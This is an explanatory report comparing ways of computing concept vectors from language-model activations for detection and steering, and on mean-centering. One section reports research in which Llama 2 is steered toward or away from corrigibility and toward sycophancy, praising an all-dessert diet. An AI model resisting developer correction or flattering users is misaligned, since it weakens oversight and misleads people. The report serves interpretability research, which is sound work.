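# Reading concept vectors from model activations: how the methods compare, and which concepts resist steering

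## What is a concept vector, and how is it used?

A concept vector is a list of numbers that represents a concept, such as truthfulness or humor, inside a language model. Researchers compute it from the model's activations, the internal numbers the model produces as it processes text. Comparing the vector with the model's activations on a new text gives an estimate of whether the concept is present there. Researchers can also add the vector to the activations while the model writes, which is meant to make the output show more of the concept. This is called steering, and it requires no retraining or change to the prompt.

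The idea predates today's language models. In 2013, researchers studying word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, found that the difference between "king" and "queen" roughly equals the difference between "man" and "woman". By 2016, researchers could shift the internal numbers of an image generator along a direction that corresponds to smiles. For language models, Subramani and colleagues (2022) found steering vectors by numerical optimization, running a new search for each one. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) instead subtracted the model's internal numbers for the prompt "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result while the model continued a new text. After the words "I hate you because", the steered model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". Later that year, Zou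 and colleagues applied related techniques, which they called representation engineering, to honesty and emotions. The field then grew quickly. In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 130 papers, most of them less than a year old.

Many of these studies changed the method for computing the vector, the concept, or both, and their results did not always agree. The rest of this report is about whether the method used to compute a concept vector from a model's activations matters, and whether steering fails for some concepts regardless of the method.

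### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the list the model computes for one token at one layer. In GPT-2-XL, the 2019 model that Turner and colleagues used for many of their tests, each activation holds 1,600 numbers.

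Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. The other part, a small network called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), transforms each token's list separately. Neither part overwrites the list it receives. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, if *h* is the activation and ℓ the number of the layer,

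h′(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + Attention(h(ℓ−1))

h(ℓ) = h′(ℓ) + MLP(h′(ℓ))

Apart from some rescaling steps that the equations leave out, the activation after any layer equals the token's starting list plus everything the layers have added so far. This running total is called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a shared channel through which the parts of the model exchange information. The additive design also makes steering simple. A vector that a researcher adds enters the stream the same way as a layer's own update, and the later layers process both together.

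Individual numbers in the list often respond to several concepts that seem unrelated. In the residual stream, there is little reason to expect each number to track one concept, because no operation there singles out individual positions in the list, so one could rotate the whole space and preserve the computation. Researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many of the numbers in fixed proportions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as a point in a space of very many dimensions. The point lies more or less far along thousands of directions, many of which correspond to something useful for predicting the next token.

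### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Elhage and colleagues popularized it in 2022, and almost every method in this field assumes some version of it. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) separates three claims covered by the word "linear": a simple classifier can read the concept off the activations; adding a direction to the activations changes the output accordingly; and each activation is a weighted sum of such directions.

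Evidence for one of these claims supports the others less than it may seem to. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes forming a representation from using it. A concept may be easy to read from an activation even if later layers don't use the concept's direction to produce the output. A vector for that direction would detect the concept well but steer the model poorly.

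The hypothesis also has a strong and a weak form. The strong form, that models represent all their concepts as directions, is probably false. GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, and several models represent the numbers they use in addition on a spiral. No single direction on a circle can mean "next day", because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Friday to Saturday. The weak form says only that some concepts have a direction. Lee and colleagues object that this is almost impossible to refute, since a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test was not among the "some". They propose testing the claim for one concept at a time, in a specified model, at a specified place in that model, and on a specified dataset.

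Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied a small model trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on activations, distinguished black pieces from white ones with 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished the current player's pieces from the opponent's with 99 percent accuracy at the fourth of seven layers. The model had a direction for whose piece it was, a concept very close to the piece color that the researchers had first looked for.

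The main mathematical arguments for linear directions cover only a model's last layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest directions in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis that models represent concepts as linear directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. For steering, this means testing in each case whether a concept has such a direction.

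### One concept from start to finish

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) describe a procedure that many later studies copied in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They worked with the chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 models. One of their concepts was corrigibility, here meaning an AI system's willingness to let people change it.

The researchers started with a dataset of questions. A typical question tells the model that its developers would like it to use more slang and less formal language, and asks for its consent. Answer A consents and answer B refuses. They made two copies of each question, one ending in the letter of the corrigible answer and one ending in the other letter. These two copies are a contrastive pair, meaning two inputs that are alike except that one shows the concept.

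Next they ran both copies in every pair through the model and recorded the activation in the residual stream at the answer letter. They averaged the activations of the corrigible copies and subtracted the average of the others, which gave one vector per layer. This reference uses "read-out method" for any procedure that turns recorded activations into a concept vector. Other read-out methods would compute a different vector from the same recordings.

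The subtraction cancels whatever the two copies share, such as the topic and the wording of the question, but not a difference that always accompanies the concept. If the corrigible answer were always A, the vector would partly represent the letter A, so Wehner and colleagues recommend randomizing the order of the answers. Panickssery and colleagues did find that the activations always separated by letter, whereas separation by behavior emerged only about a third of the way through the layers.

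To steer, they added the vector to the activation of every token after the prompt:

h becomes h + αv

Here *v* is the concept vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the concept. They tried steering at each layer in turn on 50 questions left out of the averages, and in the 7-billion-parameter model, layer 13 and its neighbors had the largest effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, steered at layer 13, the average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 without steering, 0.83 at α = 1, and 0.45 at α = −1.

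Multiple-choice answers are a narrow test, so the researchers also let the models write freely. They applied a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to the 7-billion-parameter model and gave it the opinion that people should eat only dessert at all meals. At α = 2 the model called this a great idea, while at α = −2 it declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar, calories and fat.

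### Detecting and steering

To detect a concept, a researcher projects a new activation onto the concept vector, which measures how far the activation extends in that direction, and compares the result with a threshold. For example, suppose a model's activations have only two numbers, and the average activation is (5, 2) when the concept is present and (2, −2) when it is absent. The concept vector is the difference, v = (3, 4), which has length 5. The projection of an activation *h* is h·v divided by that length, which gives 4.6 for the first average and −0.4 for the second. A natural threshold is the midpoint, 2.1. A new activation of (4, −3) projects to (12 − 12)/5 = 0, which is below the threshold, so the researcher classifies the concept as absent.

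Steering the same activation with α = 1 gives (4, −3) + (3, 4) = (7, 1), whose projection is 5, well above the threshold. This result follows from arithmetic, but whether the model's text then shows more of the concept depends on what the later layers do with the changed activation, and has to be tested by experiment.

Detection and steering need separate scores. Researchers score detection by accuracy on labeled examples. They score steering by how much the output changes, but they also need to check the quality of the text, because steering too strongly ruins it. The vector's length also affects the two tasks differently. Doubling *v* doubles the change that steering makes to the activations, but it doesn't change the detector's classifications if the threshold is also doubled.

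Steering can provide causal evidence that detection cannot: if adding a vector reliably changes a behavior, then that direction has a causal influence on it. Barez and colleagues caution against concluding more, since adding the vector may affect several concepts at once or act through a pathway the model does not normally use. Many researchers suspect that models store more concepts than their activations have dimensions. If so, the concept directions cannot all be perpendicular, and moving the activations along one direction also moves them slightly along others.

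### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Subtracting activations is a single idea, yet studies that rely on it differ in nearly everything else. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which examines whether models can notice that someone is steering them, also obtains its vectors by subtraction. Set beside the two founding papers, its procedure looks like this:

| Choice | Turner and colleagues | Panickssery and colleagues | *Steering Awareness* |
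|---|---|---|---|
| Data | One pair of short prompts | Many question pairs that differ in the answer letter | One prompt about the concept against 152 neutral words |
| Layer | Tuned for the task | Layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model | About two-thirds of the way through |
| Tokens read | All positions of the two prompts | The answer letter | The last token of the prompt |
| Tokens steered | A chosen position in the new prompt | Every token after the prompt | The last token of the prompt |
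| Strength | Tuned, typically below 15 | Small multiples, such as 1 or 2 | A multiple of the raw difference |

Each of these choices is separate from the read-out method and can change the result. The data may matter most. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that contrasting prompts often differ in length, syntax or answer format as well as in the concept, and the vector may then encode those differences. The layer matters because a direction can be weak in one layer and clear in another. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL toward the topic of weddings, the effect peaked at layer 6.

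Researchers usually read and steer in the residual stream, but they can also do so at other places within a layer. Li and colleagues (2023) shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the parallel units that make up the layer's attention part, to make answers more truthful.

Steering strength is the easiest choice to get wrong, because the same α changes the activations by different amounts when the vectors differ in length. The length of a raw difference of averages depends on the data, while some methods return a vector of length 1. If the raw difference is longer, the length-1 vector will seem weaker at α = 2, even if both point in the same direction. To compare methods, *Steering Awareness* rescales all the vectors to a common length, so that only their directions differ.

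Adding a vector usually changes the activation's length, so some researchers rescale the result to a normal length to protect the quality of the text. In the two-number example, steering lengthened the activation from 5 to about 7.1. Restoring the old length turns (7, 1) into roughly (4.9, 0.7) and cuts the projection from 5 to about 3.5. A method tested with this correction therefore steers more weakly than one tested without it.

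If two studies differ in their data or layer as well as their read-out method, readers can't tell which difference produced the better score. Researchers can avoid this by testing every method on the same recorded activations, with interventions of equal strength at the same places. But a layer that suits one method may handicap another, so they can instead tune the layer and strength separately for each method, using the same held-out examples and the same number of attempts. Both designs are defensible, but tuning only the favored method gives it an unfair advantage.

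## How do the read-out methods compute a direction?

Once a researcher has recorded the activations, the read-out methods differ only in how they compute a vector from them. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) wrote four common methods in one notation. For contrastive pair i, let h⁺ᵢ be the activation of the copy that shows the concept, h⁻ᵢ the activation of the copy that does not, and dᵢ = h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ their difference.

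| Method | Formula | Labels | Length of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | v = average of the dᵢ | Needed | Set by the data |
| PCA of paired differences | v = direction along which the dᵢ vary most | Pairs needed, labels only for the sign | Always 1 |
| PCA of activations | v = direction along which the activations vary most | Only for the sign | Always 1 |
| Logistic-regression probe | v = rescaled w, where w·h + b best predicts the label | Needed | Chosen by the researcher |

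Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which Panickssery and colleagues applied to corrigibility, uses difference in means. Principal component analysis (PCA) of differences comes from Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on representation engineering, and Li and colleagues used a probe when they shifted attention heads toward truthful answers. None of the four methods requires looking at the text the model writes. Other researchers adjust a vector until the model's output improves. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who developed the steering toolkit EasySteer, classify these methods separately, as learning-based steering.

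### Difference in means

Subtracting one class average from the other, as in the corrigibility example, gives the same vector as averaging the paired differences. The method therefore needs labels but not pairs. Pairs still help, because the topic and wording that the two examples share cancel out even in a small dataset.

Averages are easy to estimate. An activation in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model holds 4,096 numbers, so the method estimates 4,096 averages per class, and the error in each shrinks in proportion to the square root of the number of examples. Von Rütte, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2024), in *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space*, used 512 labeled examples per concept and set aside a quarter of them for testing. For detection, they kept the same direction but fitted the threshold by logistic regression instead of taking the midpoint.

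The difference-in-means vector includes any average difference between the classes and leaves out anything that varies a lot but has the same average in both. PCA looks for the directions of greatest variance, so it can pick up that shared variation and miss a small average difference.

### Principal component analysis

PCA finds the direction along which data vary most. Here, it returns the vector u of length 1 that maximizes the variance of the differences along u, which is the average of (u·(dᵢ − m))², where m is the average of the differences. The researcher hopes that the concept accounts for most of the variation between the two copies in a pair.

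A small example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose activations have only two numbers, and four contrastive pairs have the differences (2, 3), (2, −3), (2, 1) and (2, −1). In every pair, the concept raises the first number by 2. The second number rises in two pairs and falls by the same amounts in the other two, so the difference in means is (2, 0).

PCA first subtracts that average, which removes the shift that all four pairs share and leaves (0, 3), (0, −3), (0, 1) and (0, −1). All the remaining variation is in the second number, where the variance is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5. PCA therefore returns (0, 1), which is at a right angle to the difference in means.

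Skipping the subtraction doesn't help here, because the mean square of the first number is 4 and that of the second is 5, so PCA still returns (0, 1). If the concept were stronger and the first number rose by 3 in every pair, its mean square would be 9, and PCA without centering would return (1, 0). With centering, PCA would return (0, 1) however large the shift. In the ideal case, where all pairs differ by exactly the same vector, the differences have no variance, so the first principal component with centering is undefined, as Im and Li point out. PCA without centering would return the direction of that vector.

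Randomizing which copy comes first in each subtraction has nearly the same effect as skipping the centering. Flipping the sign of a difference leaves its squares unchanged, and the average of many randomly flipped differences is close to zero, so centering subtracts almost nothing.

PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction. The vectors u and −u give the same variance, so software may return either one, and steering with the wrong one pushes the model away from the concept. The usual fix is to project some labeled activations onto u and reverse the vector if the positive examples score lower on average than the negative ones, so even a method advertised as needing no labels requires a few. In the four-pair example, this check would fail because the difference in means has zero projection onto (0, 1).

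Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, show that PCA vectors can have the wrong effect in a real model. They took 15 prompts that the base version of Llama 2 7B would most likely continue with "king" and added vectors of length 10 at the last layer. The PCA vector for "male to female" made "queen" less likely relative to "king", and the PCA vector for "lowercase to uppercase" made "King" less likely. A reversed sign could explain both results, but not why a PCA vector for "French to Spanish", which should have affected neither comparison, pushed the model toward uppercase.

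PCA of the activations themselves needs no pairs. The researcher pools all the activations, subtracts their average and takes the direction of greatest variance. Von Rütte and colleagues applied PCA to differences, but they paired their examples at random, which makes their version close to this one. The difference between two randomly chosen activations varies along the same directions as the activations do, with twice the variance, so with enough data the two procedures give the same direction.

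When the classes are equally large and their averages lie a distance g apart, the gap adds g²/4 to the variance along the line between them. PCA finds the concept only if this is enough to outweigh topic, sentence length and other variation in the dataset. Marks and Tegmark (2023) met this condition in *The Geometry of Truth* by writing very uniform statements, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam". In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, the two directions of greatest variance separated the true statements from the false ones. In the 7-billion-parameter model, number comparisons clustered instead by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. Reading the activation at a statement's last word instead of the period after it also sometimes grouped statements by that word, such as all those ending in "China".

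### The weights of a classifier

A logistic-regression probe estimates the probability that a concept is present as σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probe assigns high probabilities to the correct labels. To keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training data, researchers often penalize long weight vectors, as von Rütte and colleagues did. The rescaled weights w serve as the concept vector.

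This method is closely related to difference in means. Im and Li show that if training starts from w = 0 with equally many examples in each class, the first step moves w exactly in the direction of the difference in means. At that point the probe gives every example a probability of one half, so all examples count equally in the update. In later steps, the examples that the probe already classifies well count less, and w turns away from the difference in means, sometimes substantially when there are few examples.

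Where they end up has no simple formula in general. But if each class follows a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and both have the same spread, Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression with unlimited data finds the same direction as linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that is easy to compute by hand:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the difference in means, and Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies among examples of the same class and how strongly the numbers vary together.

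For a worked example, let the first number in the activation carry the concept and let the second track something unrelated, say the formality of the text. The concept raises the first number by 1 on average and leaves the average of the second unchanged, so δ = (1, 0). Within each class both numbers have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8, so that formal texts tend to have a high first number whether or not they show the concept. The weights must satisfy Σw = δ, which gives two equations:

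w₁ + 0.8w₂ = 1

0.8w₁ + w₂ = 0

From the second equation, w₂ = −0.8w₁. Substituting this into the first gives 0.36w₁ = 1, so w is about (2.78, −2.22). This vector points in the same direction as (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees away from δ.

The tilted direction detects better because formality explains some of the noise in the first number. Projecting onto δ uses only the first number, where the class averages are 1 apart and the standard deviation within each class is also 1. If the distributions are Gaussian, a detector with its threshold at the midpoint is right 69 percent of the time. Scoring with (1, −0.8) subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first. The averages are still 1 apart, but the variance falls to 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the standard deviation is 0.6 and accuracy rises to 80 percent.

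The same tilt is a defect in steering. Adding (1, −0.8) to an activation raises the first number by 1 but also lowers the second by 0.8, which pushes the model toward informality, a change unrelated to the concept. It also moves the two numbers in opposite directions, although they usually rise and fall together in the data. Adding δ changes only the first number.

A classifier's weights are a filter, which combines the activations to get the best score, while the pattern is how the activations change when the concept appears. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) uses this distinction, which comes from brain imaging, to explain why a good probe may steer poorly. Multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix Σ recovers the pattern. In the example, Σ times (1, −0.8) gives (0.36, 0), which points the same way as δ.

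Classifiers also need more data than averages do. The covariance matrix for an activation of 4,096 numbers has about 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are fewer examples than numbers in the activation, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the formula for w can't be used. With that few examples, many weight vectors classify the training data perfectly in logistic regression, and the penalty determines which one is chosen. As the penalty approaches zero, the weights tend toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

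With too few examples, two classes can appear separated when they are not. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail? (2026)* reports a covariance-based separation score of 3.24 in a test where the true separation was known to be zero. The test used 300 examples with 768 numbers each. Estimating the class difference separately on two halves of the data reduced the score to 0.50.

A common repair is to add a constant λ to each variance before inverting:

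w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹δ

where I is the identity matrix. A very large λ swamps the covariances, and the formula returns the difference in means. As λ shrinks, the direction turns toward the discriminant. In the worked example, λ = 1 gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.4), about 22 degrees from δ, and an accuracy of 76 percent. A researcher can therefore choose any compromise between the two methods.

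The angle between two vectors does not reliably show whether they detect the same thing. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis (2026)* reports activations of 8,192 numbers that varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions. Two probes can differ along the remaining dimensions and still classify almost identically, because the activations hardly vary there. The ordinary angle measure explained 56 percent of the variation in how well truthfulness probes transferred from one dataset to another, while a measure that weighted each direction by the activations' variance along it explained 98 percent. Such differences may matter more in steering, because adding a vector moves the activation along all of the vector's directions, including those in which real activations barely vary.

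### Why a classifier's vector can have the wrong length

Steering, unlike detection, depends on the vector's length, and the length of a classifier's raw weight vector is not meaningful for this purpose. Multiplying every activation by 10 would make the difference in means 10 times longer, but the classifier would need weights only a tenth as large to produce the same probabilities. The length of the weight vector also depends on the penalty and on how long training runs. If the classes are perfectly separable and there is no penalty, the length grows without limit as training continues.

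Li and colleagues dealt with this by setting the vector's length to the standard deviation of the activations along it. Im and Li object that this length need not match the distance between the classes. If two equally large classes form tight clusters a distance g apart, the standard deviation along the line between them is g/2, so steering at α = 1 covers only half the gap. In Im and Li's own idealized example, one vector moves every negative activation exactly to its positive partner. The classifier found nearly the same direction as that vector but returned a much shorter one.

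Marks and Tegmark instead scaled each probe's vector so that adding it to the average false statement gives the same probe score as the average true statement. In the worked example, this shortens (1, −0.8) to about (0.61, −0.49). Tuning the steering strength can also correct the length if the researcher searches a wide enough range, but neither correction changes the direction.

### Im and Li's theorem

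The examples so far favor difference in means for steering, but a two-number example can be built to favor almost anything. Im and Li offer a general result, their Theorem 3.1. They treat steering as an attempt to turn each negative activation into its positive partner, and measure the error that remains by the average squared distance between the two:

L(v) = average of |h⁺ − (h⁻ + v)|²

The theorem states that the mean of the differences makes L(v) as small as possible. To see why, write d for h⁺ − h⁻ and m for the average of d. The distance is then the length of d − v, which equals (d − m) + (m − v). Squaring this and averaging over all pairs gives

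L(v) = average of |d − m|² + |m − v|²

because the cross term contains the average of d − m, which is zero. The first term does not depend on v. The second is zero when v = m and positive otherwise, so m is the best choice. This is the familiar fact that an average minimizes squared error, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions.

In the four-pair example, the average squared distance is 9 without steering. Adding the mean, (2, 0), reduces it to 5, the lowest value any constant vector can achieve. Adding the PCA vector, (0, 1) or (0, −1), increases it to 10, so by this measure steering with PCA would be worse than not steering.

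But L(v) is a distance between activations, and the theorem doesn't cover what the model writes. Getting close to the positive activations is a different goal from changing behavior as much as possible. Later layers surely respond to some directions more than others, but the result doesn't depend on treating all directions equally, because the mean also minimizes a squared distance that weights them unequally.

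Suppose the behavior depends on the sum of the two numbers. Adding the mean (2, 0) raises the sum by 2. A vector of the same length along (1, 1), about (1.41, 1.41), raises it by 2.83, the most possible for that length, but leaves a larger average squared distance to the positive activations. The mean is still optimal under the theorem, and it may be the right choice for a researcher who wants natural activations. In a real model the later layers are also nonlinear, so an activation can end up close to its target and still lead to different text.

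In practice, researchers use steering vectors in ways that depart further from the theorem's setting. Panickssery and colleagues computed their vector from activations at an answer letter and then added it to every token after the prompt, where the average difference may not be the same. A researcher who steers at α = 2 deliberately overshoots the optimum. The objective also covers only activations that start out negative. Im and Li note that it leaves out inputs on which the model already shows the behavior, and they found that steering often made results on those inputs worse.

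### Other arguments for difference in means

Marks and Tegmark reached the same preference two years earlier by asking which method recovers the direction the model uses. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, and the two are not perpendicular. If the unrelated feature is equally common in true and false statements, it cancels out of the difference in means, which then points along the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts away from the truth direction to reduce interference from the unrelated feature, as in the formality example. But if the feature is more common in true statements, it doesn't cancel, and the difference in means also includes the feature's direction.

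A mass-mean probe uses the difference in means as the concept's direction. To detect the concept in data similar to the training data, it applies the covariance correction to the score but not to the direction, which makes the detector the same as linear discriminant analysis.

The directions were computed from statements about cities and tested on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. A score of 0 means adding the vector had no effect, and a score of 1 means the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two were about equally accurate as detectors. In the 70-billion-parameter model their scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression did better at making true statements seem false, scoring 0.99 against 0.89 for difference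 in means.

As a control, Marks and Tegmark computed a difference in means from texts unrelated to truth, some with likely final words and some with unlikely ones. It scored 0.70 in the smaller model. They suspect that it worked because the true statements in the Spanish test were also more probable. Probability could also explain part of the effect of their truth vectors.

In an argument published by the research group EleutherAI, Nora Belrose supposes that later layers read the model's own version of the concept as a score β·h plus a constant, where β is unknown. Because the researcher's labels may be noisy, or the model's concept may differ from the researcher's, Belrose assumes only that the score can predict the labels better than a constant guess. Then β·δ, the average score of the positive examples minus that of the negative ones, must be positive, because otherwise the score could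 not beat a constant guess under the usual loss functions.

Adding a vector u changes the score by β·u. If u points along δ, the score rises for every β that meets the assumption. For any other direction, some β that meets the assumption makes the score fall. In the formality example, suppose β is (1, 2), so that the model's own concept includes some formality. A step of length 1 along δ raises the score by 1, while a step of the same length along the classifier's direction, (0.78, −0.62), lowers it by about 0.47. If β were instead (1, −0.8), the classifier's direction would raise the score by 1.28, more than δ would. Difference in means is therefore the safe choice when β is unknown, though not always the best one.

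The guarantee also covers only the sign of the change, so adding δ could have almost no effect if the model's score depends on it very weakly. The argument assumes that the model reads the concept linearly at the steered layer. In a later post, EleutherAI extended the reasoning from adding a concept to erasing one.

Nguyen and Leng derive a slightly different vector by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the value that makes the observed data most probable. They first scale each paired difference to length 1, so that only its direction counts. They then assume that these directions scatter symmetrically around the true concept direction μ, following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve on a sphere. The probability of observing a direction x is proportional to exp(κμ·x), where κ measures how tightly the directions cluster. The maximum-likelihood estimate of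 μ points along the sum of the scaled differences.

This derivation justifies the mean of the length-normalized differences, not the plain mean. In the four-pair example, both means point along (1, 0), but they can differ when one pair has an unusually large difference. Adding a fifth pair with the difference (2, 30) turns the plain mean by about 72 degrees, to (2, 6), but turns the normalized mean by only about 19 degrees. In the paper's experiments with truthfulness and utility, the two vectors aligned closely, which suggests that such outliers were rare or mild. The derivation assumes that a single concept direction exists, so it can't show whether a difficult concept has one.

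If these arguments are right, the best direction for steering should lie closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection does. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on three recent models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, by moving along the λ family from the discriminant to the difference in means. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount.

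Detection was best when λ equaled the average variance within a class. At that value, a random positive example scored higher than a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference in means. For truthfulness, no direction steered clearly better than the difference in means, and the direction that detected best had only 21 to 64 percent as much steering effect as the difference in means.

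For sentiment, however, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means, and a direction between the two had 27 to 56 percent more effect than the difference in means. But the texts used to compute the sentiment vectors differed from those used for steering. When Sadeghi and Becker matched them, the intermediate direction's advantage disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

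## What does mean-centering do?

Difference in means needs examples without the concept, and it is not always clear what those should be. A researcher can easily collect fantasy stories, for instance, but fantasy has no obvious opposite. The average activation over the fantasy stories alone makes a poor concept vector, so something must be subtracted from it. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) proposed subtracting the average activation over general text, which they called mean-centering.

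### The offset that all activations share

The activations of many language models sit to one side of zero, in a direction that stays much the same whatever the text is about. Researchers call this anisotropy and measure it by averaging the cosine similarity of many pairs of activations from ordinary text. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, so the average would be close to 0 if the activations surrounded zero evenly.

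Jorgensen and colleagues found such an offset in the residual stream of every model they report measuring. The offset was large in GPT-J-6B and GPT-NeoX-20B and much smaller in the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. In the larger GPT-2 models, it was slight at the start and grew over the first few layers. The idea of subtracting it came from work on word embeddings. In 2018, Mu and Viswanath subtracted the average embedding from every word's embedding and then removed the few directions that still dominated, which improved the embeddings' performance on language tasks.

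Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation recorded on the target dataset as a sum of three parts:

xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction of the concept, and αᵢ is how strongly the concept is present at that token (not the steering strength). The offset b is the same for all activations, and the noise vᵢ is everything else about the text. If the noise is independent across activations and has a mean of zero, averaging many activations cancels it out and leaves αf + b, where α is the average of the αᵢ. The average over general text should be close to b alone, so subtracting it leaves αf, which points in the concept's direction.

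The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the target dataset and average the activations at one layer over all tokens.
2. Do the same for a sample of general text. For GPT-2, this was 200 short documents from a reconstruction of the model's own training data.
3. Subtract the average for general text from the average for the target dataset.
4. Multiply the result by the steering strength and add it to the activation of the last token while the model writes.

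For example, suppose b = (10, 0), f = (0, 1) and α = 1. The plain average over the target dataset is (10, 1). Its cosine similarity with f is 1/√101, or about 0.1, so it is almost at right angles to the concept. Subtracting b gives (0, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 1 with f. Suppose a second concept has the direction (0, −1), the opposite of f. Its plain average is (10, −1), and the two plain averages have a cosine similarity of 0.98.

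A higher steering strength does not solve the problem. Steering a neutral activation, (10, 0), at a strength of 3 gives (40, 3) with the plain average and (10, 3) with the centered vector. The second number rises by 3 in both cases, but transformer layers rescale each activation before they process it, so the size of the second number relative to the first matters more. That ratio is 0.3 with the centered vector and 0.075 with the plain average. With the plain average, it stays below 0.1 at any steering strength.

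### How centering relates to difference in means

A contrastive difference removes the offset automatically, because b is in both averages. Jorgensen and colleagues suspect that earlier contrastive methods worked partly for this reason. The two approaches are in fact closer than that. General text usually contains some examples of the concept, so let p be their share, and let μ⁺ and μ⁻ be the average activations with and without the concept. Then

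general average = pμ⁺ + (1 − p)μ⁻

μ⁺ − general average = (1 − p)(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The centered vector is therefore the difference in means multiplied by 1 − p. If 5 percent of the general text shows the concept, the centered vector is 95 percent as long as the difference in means, and if half of the text does, it is half as long. The direction stays the same, and a higher steering strength makes up for the lost length. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes subtracting the average over the full dataset, including the examples of the behavior, as a common heuristic when researchers have no matched counterexamples.

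The same algebra applies to several concepts. For each of 11 languages, *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) subtracts the average over the other ten from the average for that language. If every language counts equally, subtracting the average over all 11 would give a vector in the same direction, 10/11 as long.

All this assumes that the target dataset resembles the examples of the concept in the general text. If it also differs from the general text in topic, style or length, the centered vector includes those differences. The fantasy stories in the 2023 experiments were at most ten lines long and came from GPT-3.5, while the general text came from web pages. Suppose the example had a third number for style, and every target text scored 2 higher on it than general text. The centered vector would become (0, 1, 2), whose cosine similarity with the concept is only 0.45. Collecting more stories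 wouldn't help, because they would all have the same style and this part of the noise would not average to zero.

Text length can also matter because of the first token. In many models, this token is an attention sink, meaning that attention heads attend to it heavily regardless of its content, and its activation often has a far larger norm than the others. Suppose its norm is 1,000, and compare stories of 100 tokens with web pages of 400. The first token contributes 10 to the average for the stories but only 2.5 to the average for the web pages, so a difference of 7.5 remains after centering. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) leaves the first token out of its averages because it is an attention sink.

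### The 2023 experiments

Jorgensen and colleagues demonstrated the offset in GPT-2 XL. They had GPT-3.5 write 200 stories in each of three genres and computed a vector for each genre at layer 29 of GPT-2 XL. They used a technique called the logit lens to list the tokens whose vectors had the largest inner product with each genre vector. Without centering, the top five tokens were the same for all three genres: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". With centering, the list for fantasy included "enchanted" and "magical", the list for science fiction included "interstellar", and the list for sports included "victorious" and "cheering".

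The lowest-ranked tokens suggest that the centered vectors also captured style. At layer 40, "Anyway" and "Basically" ranked near the bottom for both fantasy and sports. These words have little to do with either genre, but they are more common in casual web prose than in short stories. At layer 1, the bottom of the fantasy list included "Advertisement", "News" and "Reply", which also look like traces of web pages.

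To test steering, the researchers cut stories in half and added a centered vector at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small to make it continue them in a different genre. They counted word stems that occurred at least twice in the stories of one genre and never in the others. In all three pairings, such as sports to fantasy, steering made words from the new genre more frequent and words from the old genre less frequent than in unsteered text. In an example from Llama 2 7B, the prompt was about a boy who had been out kicking a football. He announced that he would become a professional player in the unsteered continuation, but found a magical fairy in the garden when the model was steered toward fantasy. Style is probably less of a problem here than in the token lists, because the model was continuing a short story written by GPT-3.5. But the word counts compare steering only with no steering, so they don't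 show how much centering contributed.

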